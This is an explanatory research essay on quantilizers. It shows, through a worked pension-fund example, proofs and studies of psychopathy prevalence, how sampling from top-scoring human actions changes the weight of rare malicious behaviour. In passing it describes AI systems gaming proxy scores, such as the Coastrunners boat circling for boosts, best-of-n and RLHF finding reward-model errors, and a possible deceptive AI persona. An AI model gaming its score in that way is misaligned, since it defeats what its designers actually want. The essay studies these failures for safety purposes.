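# Rare malicious people and the harm they do: how much they matter to an AI system that samples from the best-scoring human actions

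## Quantilizers, human behaviour and the few who mean harm

A quantilizer is a proposed AI system that ranks possible actions by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction, whereas an ordinary optimizer takes the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor introduced the design in a 2016 workshop paper while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. The actions come from a *base distribution*, which gives each possible action a probability. The usual proposal is to use the actions humans would take. Humans rarely do anything catastrophic, so a system that stays close to human behaviour should rarely do so either.

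But some people mean harm, and picking from the top of a ranking may give their actions more or less weight than they have in the general population. Whether their weight rises or falls, and whether the resulting risk is large enough to justify changing the design, depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how people behave.

### The trouble with the best-scoring action

Nobody can write down everything they care about, so designers give an AI system a *proxy score*, a measure that captures only part of what they want. The score and the goal usually move together. *Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) gives the example of a paperclip factory. A factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely high number is probably doing something the owner would hate. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity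 tends to break down once people use it to control something. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's workshop paper, gives an example with higher stakes, in which a system whose only task is to win money on the stock market has no reason to avoid crashing the market in the process.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several small cases where this has already happened. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners went round in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for speed evolved large legs and fell over.

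An optimizer searches for the highest score, so it tends to pick actions whose scores most overstate how well they serve the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that this problem may not show up under weak optimization. The score seems to be a good proxy for the goal until the search is strong enough to go beyond ordinary actions.

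A quantilizer limits this because actions that humans rarely take remain unlikely to be chosen. For example, one way to lower the cancer rate is to raise the rate of some other fatal illness, and a poorly designed score might rank that plan first. Almost no human would attempt it, so its probability is tiny in the base distribution and still small when the quantilizer samples from the top-scoring actions.

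### A thousand plans

Suppose a pension fund collects 1,000 people's plans for investing its money over the next year, and a program forecasts each plan's profit, which serves as the proxy score. An optimizer takes the top plan. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, where *q* is the fraction it keeps, discards the bottom 900 and picks one of the remaining 100 at random. The top plan could be brilliant, but it could also rank first because of a bug in the forecast, or consist of spreading a false rumour about a company and selling its shares before anyone checks. The optimizer is certain to pick that plan, whereas the quantilizer has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it.

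If five of the 1,000 plans are malicious, the *malicious share*, *p*, is 0.5%. If malice is unrelated to forecast profit, malicious plans reach the top 100 about as often as other plans, and the chance of drawing one stays at 0.5%. If all five reach the top 100, the chance is 5%. If all five are in the bottom 900, it is zero. *Enrichment* is the malicious share among the selected actions divided by the malicious share in the base distribution, so it is 1, 10 and 0 in these three cases. It cannot exceed 1/*q*, which is 10 for this fund.

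Taylor's guarantee has the same form. The expected harm from a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and for one that keeps the top 1% it is at most a hundred times, however flawed the scoring is. This is reassuring only if the base distribution has very low expected harm.

*Quantilization*, a short reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply to readers in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train one an open problem. A close relative, best-of-*n* sampling, is used in practice. It draws *n* outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that the method's ability to find a rare exploit depends on how probable the exploit was in the base distribution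 and on the number of draws.

### Which humans?

The case for sampling from human behaviour rests partly on its track record and partly on the information it contains that the score leaves out. The pension fund never wrote "do not crash the market" into its forecast, but very few of its 1,000 planners would propose crashing it. Carey makes this argument in a forum post, *When to use quantilization* (2019), reasoning that a teacher may forget to mention some failures when setting the score, but ought not to leave out the mistakes that the teacher often makes. That seems right for a teacher who means well, but a malicious demonstrator supplies examples of exactly what the score fails to penalize. Carey's formal condition allows for some of this, since it requires only that the hidden loss, averaged over all the demonstrations, stay below a limit.

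"Human" can also refer to different groups of people. If the fund draws on the whole adult population, it gets malicious people in their ordinary proportion, along with many people who know nothing about investing. Their plans make the typical plan worse, so *q* has to be smaller before the surviving plans are any good, and a smaller *q* means a weaker guarantee.

It could hire a group instead. Interviews and background checks may screen out some of the people who would abuse the position, but the position may attract others. In Carey's experiment with a simulated hopping robot, Carey and a student volunteer produced the demonstrations themselves, so every contributor was known. For a pinball game, Carey took 380 recorded games from an existing dataset, which is closer to trusting strangers.

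The fund could instead choose one carefully vetted person. The malicious share would be close to zero if the vetting works, but could be close to one if it fails, because there are no other people in the distribution to dilute it. A very accurate model of one person in one situation also predicts nearly the same action every time, which leaves little to rank. To get a range of plans, the designer would have to vary the circumstances, such as the order in which the options come up.

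The fourth candidate, a model trained on human text, is the easiest to build. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, suggests prompting such a model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The post concedes that the model might "sample a person who isn't so good" but who thinks of themselves as good, and so fits the prompt. Drawing many samples and keeping only the few that score highest may produce stranger characters, including a deceptive AI that pretends to be a capable and well-meaning biologist. One commenter thought the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering mattered fairly little compared with the possibility that the training distribution was never safe. Novelists also describe far more poisonings than people carry out, so the share of malicious characters in a text model's output may differ from the share of malicious people among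 those who wrote the text.

The designer needs to know how the chosen humans, whoever they are, would act in the system's position. Their ordinary conduct is indirect evidence of this, because someone who has only ever handled petty cash might behave differently in charge of a pension fund.

### One rotten apple

Demski and Garrabrant explain the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, and nobody has to inspect each apple. Someone who optimized as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad ones.

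The image works because the apple is picked without regard to anything correlated with rot. A quantilizer's pick is only partly random. It first ranks the apples, say by redness, then picks at random from the reddest tenth. Suppose one apple in a heap of 1,000 is rotten. If rot is unrelated to redness, the chance of picking that apple is still one in 1,000. If the rotten apple is unusually red and makes the top tenth, the chance rises to one in 100. If it is dull brown, it is excluded and the chance falls to zero.

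The story also involves only one pick. Someone who picks from the unsorted heap 1,000 times, putting the apple back each time, has a 63% chance of getting the rotten one at least once. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly, although this accumulation of risk is not the only reason.

One malicious planner could do far more harm than one rotten apple. Suppose 999 of the fund's 1,000 planners would lose it nothing, and the last would steal all of its $1 billion. The average loss per draw from the whole group is $1 million, or 0.1% of the fund, which the trustees might accept as a normal cost of business. A distribution can be safe on average in this sense even when one person accounts for all of its danger.

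### Traits, acts, harm and error

Four things are easy to run together when people talk about a malicious few, and the pension fund shows how they come apart.

A person can have malicious traits, such as callousness or a taste for manipulation, and still submit a harmless plan. A callous financial adviser, for example, may recommend an index fund because it is easy and the fee is the same. The base distribution counts actions, so its malicious share may be well below the fraction of people with such traits. In principle it could also be higher, since people without these traits sometimes act out of spite or under orders.

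A malicious act is one done with the intention to harm, though the boundary is blurry. An embezzler who steals from pensioners mostly wants money and may bear them no ill will. It still makes sense to count embezzlement as malicious, because the pensioners' loss is the means of getting the money, not a side effect.

Many malicious acts never cause serious harm. A person who plans to hurt someone by spreading a false rumour, for example, may find that nobody believes it.

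Honest planners can also cause harm by mistake. One might propose to borrow heavily and invest the proceeds, overlooking that a modest fall in prices would wipe out the fund. Borrowing raises the forecast profit, so this plan could easily rank in the top 100. The quantilizer raises the weight of an honest mistake as readily as that of a fraud, and there may be many more mistakes than frauds. A designer who removed every malicious person from the base distribution would still have to deal with these mistakes.

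These distinctions matter because each kind of evidence measures something different. A personality questionnaire measures traits. A criminal conviction shows that someone committed an act, was caught and was found guilty. A company's loss figures often combine theft with losses from foolish mistakes.

### Heavy tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when its extreme values are common enough to contribute much of the total. (Formally, its tail falls more slowly than any exponential.) If 1,000 thefts consist of 900 of $100, 90 of $1,000, nine of $10,000 and one of $100,000, the total is $370,000, and the ten largest thefts, 1% of the cases, make up just over half of it. If the four sizes were instead $100, $200, $300 and $400, with the same frequencies, the ten largest thefts would make up less than 3% of the total.

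If harm follows the first pattern, the average malicious act is a poor guide to the danger. A researcher who examined 100 of the 1,000 thefts at random would have a 90% chance of missing the largest, which alone accounts for 27% of the losses. Similarly, a few people can cause much of the harm. *Concentration of harm* is the share of all recorded harm caused by a given small share of people.

Tails also matter for the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the gap between the true goal and the measure. When that gap has a long tail, optimizing the measure can work against the true goal.

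### The quantities that matter

How much a designer should worry about the few malicious people depends first on the malicious share, *p*. This is the fraction of actions in the base distribution, performed with the access the system will have, that someone intends as harmful.

How much malicious people matter also depends on how well their actions score. A rare action can still get a high score it doesn't deserve. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, two with a probability of 49% each and one with 2%. The rare output is the least acceptable but gets the highest reward, because the reward includes a spurious component that favours it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that, in best-of-*n* sampling, a rare unsafe group with the heavier tail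 of scores comes to dominate the selection as the number of draws grows. But malicious actions don't necessarily score well. Many are impulsive or stupid, and a decent scoring method would put those near the bottom.

The expected harm from malice per draw is the chance that the draw is malicious (the malicious share times the enrichment) multiplied by the average harm of the malicious actions that survive the cut. Those actions may be more harmful than malicious actions in general. A competent embezzler, for example, probably writes a more profitable-looking plan than a clumsy one and also steals more without being caught.

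The last quantity, *q*, is the only one the designer sets directly. Demski and Garrabrant compare the acceptable level of risk, which fixes *q*, to a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned but also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning. If the pension fund keeps only its top ten plans and all five malicious ones are among them, half of all draws are malicious. If it keeps all 1,000, the share falls back to 0.5%, but the fund gains nothing from ranking the plans.

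## How selection changes the weight of a rare group

However good or bad the score is, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of an action by at most 1/*q*. The pension fund's arithmetic follows from this general rule, as does most of what anyone can prove about the malicious people in a base distribution. The rule also explains the cases where it restrains them little or not at all.

### The exact definition

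Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution. In Carey's definition, the quantilizer ranks the actions by score and, starting from the best, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches *q*. Each action counted in full gets a new probability of *D*(*a*)/*q*. The last action added may count only in part, and it gets whatever probability makes the new probabilities sum to 1. All lower-scoring actions get zero.

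Suppose there are four possible actions, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% from the worst score to the best, and *q* is 10%. The top 10% consists of the best action's full 5% and 5 of the second-best action's 15 percentage points, so the quantilizer picks each of them half the time. The best action is now ten times as likely as before, the second-best is a little over three times as likely, and the other two are never picked.

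When *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches an optimizer limited to actions that have some probability in the base distribution.

The proof that no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely is short. Actions below the border have a new probability of zero, and actions above it have exactly *D*(*a*)/*q*, so only the border action needs any work. That action and everything above it have a total probability of at least *q*, since otherwise the count would have gone further down the list. So

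*D*(border) ≥ *q* − (total probability above the border).

Dividing both sides by *q* gives

*D*(border)/*q* ≥ 1 − (total probability above the border)/*q*,

and the right-hand side is the border action's new probability.

Summing over actions extends the rule to any group of them, so a group's enrichment cannot exceed 1/*q*. MIRI applies the same reasoning to an old objection to AI systems that look for a good-enough result, which is that such a system could build a ruthless optimizer to do the job, because that would be good enough. A quantilizer will seldom do this if the base distribution makes it very unlikely.

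### The limit on hidden harm

Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Write *Q*(*a*) for the action's probability after selection. Then

expected hidden cost = Σ *Q*(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*)·*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected hidden cost in the base distribution.

This is Taylor's guarantee, and it holds for any score because the score appears nowhere in the derivation.

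The middle step multiplies both sides of an inequality by *c*(*a*), which is valid only if *c*(*a*) isn't negative. Suppose instead that half the planners would secretly lose the fund $1 million and the other half would secretly make it $1 million. The average hidden cost is zero, and so is any multiple of it. But if the losing plans happen to score higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 50% keeps only those plans and loses $1 million every time. MIRI notes in its summary of Taylor's results that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

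The condition is easy to meet for malice alone. If we count only the harm from malicious actions and give every other action a cost of zero, the cost is never negative, so the harm from malice is at most 1/*q* times what it was in the base distribution. This bound holds even if honest planners' hidden gains and losses are so large that nobody can promise anything about the fund's overall result.

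Taylor also proved that no other method does better on these terms. If a method makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely, all of the hidden cost could come from that action, and the expected cost would exceed the limit. Among methods that make no action more than 1/*q* times as likely, the highest expected score comes from giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as that rule allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

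The worst case in this argument is a mathematical device, but it is plausible when people are malicious, because a swindler who knows how the fund's forecast works will try to write a plan that is both harmful and high-scoring.

A designer might instead reward the system both for a high score and for resembling humans. Carey points out that maximizing a weighted sum of the two selects a single action. If the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has zero probability in the base distribution, and there is no limit on how large its hidden loss could be.

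### When hidden effects can be good

Planners can also do good that the score misses, for example by quietly moving the fund's money out of a bank that is about to fail. Carey extends Taylor's result to cover this by treating the true value of an action as its score plus a *hidden reward*, which may be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the average hidden reward in the base distribution is at least −*k*. A quantilizer's guarantee then depends on how good or bad a hidden reward could be.

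Suppose the fund's plans have an average forecast profit of $10 million, with an average of $25 million for the top 10% and a forecast of $30 million for the best plan. Let *k* be $1 million, so the average plan has a hidden loss of at most $1 million.

If hidden rewards are never positive, Taylor's original limit applies. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% has an expected hidden loss of at most $10 million, so its expected true value is at least $15 million. Imitating the planners guarantees an expected value of only $9 million. Choosing the best plan is far riskier, because that one plan in a thousand could carry the whole group's hidden loss of $1 billion.

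If hidden rewards can be positive but never exceed some amount *c*, then *c* minus the hidden reward is a cost that is never negative, and the earlier derivation works again. The expected hidden reward after selection is at least

−*k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If *c* is $1 million, the guaranteed floor on the hidden reward falls from −$10 million to −$19 million, and the quantilizer's guarantee falls to $6 million, which is worse than imitation. The possibility of good deeds weakens the guarantee because they can offset larger hidden losses in the base distribution's average. If a few planners quietly saved the fund money, their savings would mask some of the malicious planners' harm in the group's average, and a quantilizer could keep the malicious plans and discard the ones that offset them.

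Now suppose hidden losses have a limit, perhaps because insurance covers any loss beyond $2 million, but hidden gains do not. The optimizer then guarantees $28 million, the best forecast minus the largest possible loss. The quantilizer guarantees only $23 million, because all 100 plans it keeps could carry the full $2 million loss while hidden gains among the other 900 keep the overall average acceptable. If the largest possible loss were $1 billion, imitation would have the best guarantee, at $9 million. Carey proves that in this setting either optimization or imitation always gives the best guarantee, and never a quantilizer with *q* strictly between 0 and 1.

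If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Any other method makes at least one action more common and at least one less common. The action that becomes more common could have a large hidden loss that, in the base distribution, is cancelled out by a hidden gain on the action that becomes less common. After the change, the loss would outweigh the gain, and since both could be as large as one likes, so could the net loss.

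Which of these cases applies is partly a matter of judgement. The hidden upside is probably limited for a plan to invest a pension fund for one year, but it may not be for a plan to run a country for a decade.

### The malicious share after selection

The limit on hidden harm is a worst case. To find the actual weight of malicious actions, the designer also needs *s*, the chance that a malicious action lands in the top *q*.

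A fraction *p* of the base distribution is malicious, and a fraction *s* of that makes the cut, so malicious actions in the top *q* have a total probability of *p* × *s*. The whole top section has a probability of *q*. The malicious share among selected actions is therefore

*p* × *s* / *q*,

and the enrichment is *s*/*q*. Since *s* can't exceed 1 and no share can exceed 100%, the highest possible malicious share is *p*/*q* or 100%, whichever is smaller.

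If *p* is 1%, ten of the fund's 1,000 plans are malicious. The results for two values of *q* are as follows:

| How malicious plans score | Malicious share, *q* = 10% | Malicious share, *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All at the bottom | 0% | 0% |
| Like other plans | 1% | 1% |
| All at the top | 10% | 100% |

When malicious plans score like other plans, *s* equals *q* and the two cancel, so the malicious share stays the same however selective the fund is. But if the malicious plans all score at the top, cutting *q* from 10% to 1% raises their share from 10% to 100%, because the ten plans that survive are the ten malicious ones.

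The ceiling reaches 100% once *q* falls to *p*. A designer who sets *q* below *p* gets no protection from rarity alone and has to rely on evidence that malicious actions don't score especially well. A selection that small also can't include every malicious action. A fund that keeps only its top five plans can include at most five of the ten malicious ones, so *s* is at most 50%, although the selected share can still be 100%.

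The value of *s* also depends on *q*. Malicious plans might be common in the top 10% but absent from the top 1%, or rare in the top 10% but common in the top 1%, so a value measured at one cutoff may be misleading at another.

### Scores on a bell curve

Real malicious actions presumably fall between the extremes in the table. To model such cases, suppose that honest plans' scores follow one normal distribution and malicious plans' scores follow another. The threshold is the honest plans' 99th percentile, which is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. This is very close to the true cutoff for *q* = 1% as long as malicious plans are a small part of those that pass.

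If the malicious plans score half a standard deviation worse on average, they must score 2.83 standard deviations above their own mean to pass. About 0.24% of them pass, compared with 1% of honest plans, so the enrichment is about 0.24. If they score half a standard deviation better, 3.4% of them pass and the enrichment is about 3.4. An advantage of one full standard deviation gives an enrichment of about 9.

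A difference in spread matters as well. If malicious plans have the same average score as honest ones but 1.5 times the spread, a score that is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for an honest plan is only 1.55 standard deviations above it for a malicious one. About 6% pass, for an enrichment of about 6. The table gives the same calculation for a looser and a stricter threshold:

| Malicious scores, compared with honest ones | Honest top 10% | Honest top 1% | Honest top 0.1% |
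|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lower by 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Mean higher by 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Mean higher by 1 | 3.9 | 9 | 18 |
| Same mean, 1.5 times the spread | 2.0 | 6 | 20 |
| Mean lower by 0.5, 1.5 times the spread | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.3 |

The last row is the most worrying. Malicious plans there are three times as common in the top 1% as in the base distribution, even though the typical malicious plan scores clearly worse than the typical honest plan. This could happen if most malicious people are impulsive and a few are very capable. A researcher who compared averages would wrongly conclude that selecting on the score makes malicious plans rarer, so evidence on whether malicious actions "score well" has to concern the best of them.

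The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that either group's scores follow a bell curve. Holding the threshold fixed also slightly exaggerates the higher figures. With a malicious share of 1% and an advantage of one standard deviation, moving the threshold so that exactly 1% of all plans pass lowers the enrichment from 9.2 to about 8.7.

### Heavy-tailed harm

The malicious share is the fraction of actions that are malicious, so it doesn't distinguish a plan that wastes $5,000 from one that empties the fund. Taylor's limit on hidden cost correctly accounts for this difference as long as the average harm in the base distribution is finite and the designer knows that average. If harm is heavy-tailed, the average may be infinite, and even a finite average is hard to estimate.

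In the earlier case, one planner in 1,000 would steal $1 billion. A designer who investigates 500 planners chosen at random from a very large population has a 61% chance of finding no thief, and would then estimate the average hidden harm at zero instead of $1 million. The designer would need to investigate about 3,000 planners to have a 95% chance of finding at least one thief. Carey makes the related point that quantilizers in practice learn from a sample of demonstrations and have no direct access to the base distribution. The theorems are about the distribution itself, so they don't automatically apply to a system built from a sample.

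Errors are harder to notice when there is a range of possible harms. A common model of heavy tails is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance of exceeding an amount *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.1, the largest 1% of cases account for about 66% of the total. *Estimation Bias in Quantile Contributions* finds that samples from this distribution tend to understate that share, because a typical sample contains too few of the largest cases, and that the error is still significant with 100 million observations. If serious harm has a tail this heavy, even very large data sets will tend to make it look less concentrated than it is.

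With α at 1 or below, the average is infinite. Taylor's limit on expected harm, which is 1/*q* times the average, is then infinite too, so it rules nothing out. Harm in the real world can't be infinite, because a thief can't steal more than the fund holds, but the average can still be very large. Suppose that malicious plans each cause at least $1,000 of harm, that α is 0.5, and that the loss stops when the money runs out. Half of these plans then cause less than $4,000 of harm, but the average is about $2 million if the fund holds $1 billion and about $20 million if it holds $100 billion. Because the average depends mainly on how much there is to steal, records of small thefts are of little use in estimating it. An AI system with access to more money than any of the humans it imitates would need an estimate of harm on that larger scale.

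### Heavy-tailed errors in the score

A heavy tail in harm means that malicious draws do more harm on average than most examples would suggest. The score's errors can also have a heavy tail, which makes it more likely that the best-scoring actions rank highly because of an error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse this second problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an action and *X* is the error. They mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which developers train a language model to produce text that scores highly with a second model, which is trained on people's judgements. To stop the language model from straying too far, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for its *KL divergence* from the original model. KL divergence measures how different two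 distributions are. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one.

The paper's first theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with as high a mean as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as one likes. The proof assigns a total probability of *c*/*t* to all values above some very large number *t*, where *c* is a constant. These values all exceed *t*, so they add at least about *c* to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about *c*/*t* times the logarithm of one over the tail's original probability. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* increases.

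For example, suppose the chance of an error greater than *t* is 1/*t*², for *t* of at least 1. The average error is then 2, and the chance of an error greater than a million is one in a trillion. Raising that chance to one in 10,000 increases the average error by about 200, yet the KL divergence from the original distribution is less than 0.002.

A quantilizer with *q* = 1% can make those extreme errors at most 100 times as likely, whereas the distribution in the example makes them 100 million times as likely. Even if the quantilizer ranks actions purely by their error, the average error rises only to 20, although its KL divergence is 4.6, more than 2,000 times that of the example distribution. A limit on how much more likely any one action can become protects against rare disasters better than a limit on the average change.

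By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed distributions, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean, which returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. Their third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, using the fact that the score depends only on the finished text. Together, these results imply that if true value is light-tailed and the errors make the score heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the original. The error doesn't have to be independent of true value.

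The more hopeful results do require it. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues also consider selection by a threshold, where the system takes only actions that score at least *t*. This is very close to quantilization, since lowering *q* raises the threshold. Both of their theorems about this case assume that the error and the true value are independent. If the error is *subexponential* (a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected actions falls back to the average in the base distribution. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a bell curve's is, and true value has no upper limit,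 this average rises without limit.

The difference arises because a very large sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme value. When an action scores a thousand times higher than usual, an enormous error is a more likely explanation than a moderate error combined with unusually high quality.

In the heavy-tailed case, the actions a quantilizer selects end up as good as the average human action. If the error is also unrelated to malice, the malicious share returns to *p*, and the main loss is that ranking the actions no longer helps. The danger comes when malicious actions tend to have larger errors. For example, a profit forecast that ignores the penalties for fraud may overrate a plan to spread a false rumour, and then malicious plans account for a disproportionate share of the largest errors.

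Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and they show that a natural way of relaxing it doesn't work. Suppose that true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is perfectly accurate except for mediocre actions, those with a true value between −1 and 1, where it has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true value, so the score is unbiased, and all the tails are light. Yet nearly all of the very highest scores go to mediocre actions with large positive errors, because actions that are truly that good are much rarer.

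How heavy the tails are depends on the score. The open-source reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that their errors are light-tailed too. But they note that financial returns are heavy-tailed, which is a problem for a pension fund that ranks plans by profit. The fund could cap the score, so that any profit above $50 million counts as $50 million. But a capped score gives a trading system no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses, and avoiding huge losses is among the things pensioners care about most.

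### One decision after another

Risk builds up over repeated choices. If the fund makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 63%. After 500 choices it is over 99%. To keep the chance below 5% over 100 choices, no more than about one in 2,000 selected actions can be malicious. If the designer doesn't know how malicious actions score and has to assume the worst, a quantilizer with *q* = 10% meets that limit only if no more than about one in 20,000 actions in the base distribution is malicious.

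It matters a lot whether the draws are independent. If the system instead picks one person at random at the start and imitates that person for all 100 choices, the expected number of malicious choices is still one, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance that all 100 are malicious (assuming that malicious people always act maliciously). Which method is better depends on the kind of harm. If a single malicious act can empty the fund, imitating one person throughout is safer. If serious harm takes sustained effort over many decisions, independent draws are safer, because an occasional malicious choice would be surrounded by honest ones.

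If a system ranks the options separately at each step, the probability of each step can rise by a factor of 1/*q*, so the probability of a particular sequence of *n* steps can rise by a factor of (1/*q*)^*n*. For example, suppose an embezzlement takes three steps: adding a fake supplier to the accounts, approving its invoice and deleting the email trail. If each step independently has a 1% chance in the base distribution, all three occur together one time in a million. A system that quantilizes each step with *q* = 10% could raise each chance to 10%, so the whole sequence would happen one time in 1,000. A system that ranks complete three-step plans and quantilizes once could raise the chance to at most one in 100,000.

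This compounding doesn't occur if the hidden harm is the sum of a separate harm from each step and the steps don't affect one another. Each step's expected harm is then at most 1/*q* times its original value, so the same is true of the total. Buying overpriced office furniture 100 times might be an example. Compounding applies to harms that depend on a combination of steps, each of which may look harmless by itself, as is often the case with competent fraud.

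Quantilizing whole plans keeps the original guarantee but raises scores much less than quantilizing each decision. Suppose the fund makes 100 independent decisions whose scores all follow the same bell curve. If it takes the top 10% of options at each decision, the average score per decision rises by about 1.75 standard deviations. If it ranks complete sequences of 100 decisions and takes the top 10% of those, the average rises by only about 0.18 standard deviations, because high and low scores largely cancel out within a long sequence. Recovering the larger gain would require a *q* so small that the guarantee would be worthless. According to MIRI, further work is needed to find out whether some variant of the quantilizer can do better in repeated games.

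## Interviews and questionnaires: how common malicious traits are

The pension fund might want to know how many of its 1,000 planners are likely to be callous, manipulative or cruel. Most research on this concerns *psychopathy*, a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial conduct, and that people have to different degrees. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) collects published studies of ordinary adults, whose estimates of how common psychopathy is range from 0% to 21%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers measured the traits, whom they studied, and how high a score they required to count someone as a psychopath.

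### Ratings by a trained interviewer

The standard instrument for measuring psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person and reads their case files, which make it harder for a charming liar to get a low score. The rater then scores 20 items, such as lack of remorse, from 0 (does not apply) to 2 (fully applies), for a total between 0 and 40. Researchers usually count 30 or more as psychopathy, and some use 25 to pick out a milder, "subclinical" level.

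Hare developed the checklist in prisons, so a few of its items cover juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes. A callous planner who has never been caught scores nothing on these items. Hervey Cleckley, whose clinical description from the 1940s influenced Hare, thought that many psychopaths never commit a crime. *What is malevolence?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prefers estimates from a wider range of instruments because it argues that the people most likely to do large-scale harm are those who avoid conviction.

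A shorter screening version has 12 items and a maximum score of 24, and a rater can complete it without files. The usual thresholds are 18 for psychopathy and 13 for the subclinical level.

### Questionnaires

It is much cheaper to ask people about themselves. The short form of the Self-Report Psychopathy scale has 29 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). *Behavioral and Psychological Predictors of Multiple-Perpetrator Rape Proclivity*, which used the scale in a community sample of men, gives an example from each of its four parts:

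- manipulation: "I would get a kick out of 'scamming' someone"
- callousness: "I never feel guilty over hurting others"
- erratic lifestyle: "I keep getting in trouble for the same things over and over"
- antisocial behaviour: "I have threatened people into giving me money, clothes, or makeup"

A questionnaire like this can identify callous people who have no criminal record, provided they answer honestly. But only some of the statements are about anything like malice, and a person can get a fairly high total by being reckless and disorganized. Other questionnaires give points for traits that many people would like to have. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory, for example, counts fearlessness, social influence and immunity to stress, so a calm and persuasive surgeon who wishes nobody harm would get points for those traits.

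To turn scores into a percentage, researchers need a threshold. Many questionnaires have no validated threshold, as Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*. Some researchers therefore set one at a fixed number of standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, 6.7% of people score more than 1.5 standard deviations above it. If everyone became half as callous and the researchers recalculated the average and the standard deviation, the measured prevalence would still be 6.7%.

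### Sixteen samples

The 2021 meta-analysis combined 16 samples from 15 studies, with 11,497 adults in total. Its overall estimate is that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, but the figure varies a lot between groups of samples:

| Samples | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or its screening version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
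| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of particular organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

About 97% of the variation between the samples is due to something other than chance, so the 4.5% figure is an average of studies that measured quite different things.

The rates from questionnaires are four or five times higher than those from interviews, but some of that gap may be due to who was sampled. All seven student samples in the meta-analysis filled in questionnaires, while three of the four samples that raters scored with a version of the PCL-R came from the general community. When Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues put both factors into one analysis, the type of sample still had a clear effect, whereas the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).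 With only 16 samples, this doesn't show that the instrument is unimportant, and nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the questionnaires and how much to the students.

Students may really score higher, since psychopathic traits decline with age. But the thresholds in the student studies were also loose. Two counted anyone who scored 3 or more on at least half of 16 statements. Others used a statistical program to sort respondents into clusters with similar answers, then counted everyone in the cluster that looked most psychopathic, with no minimum score.

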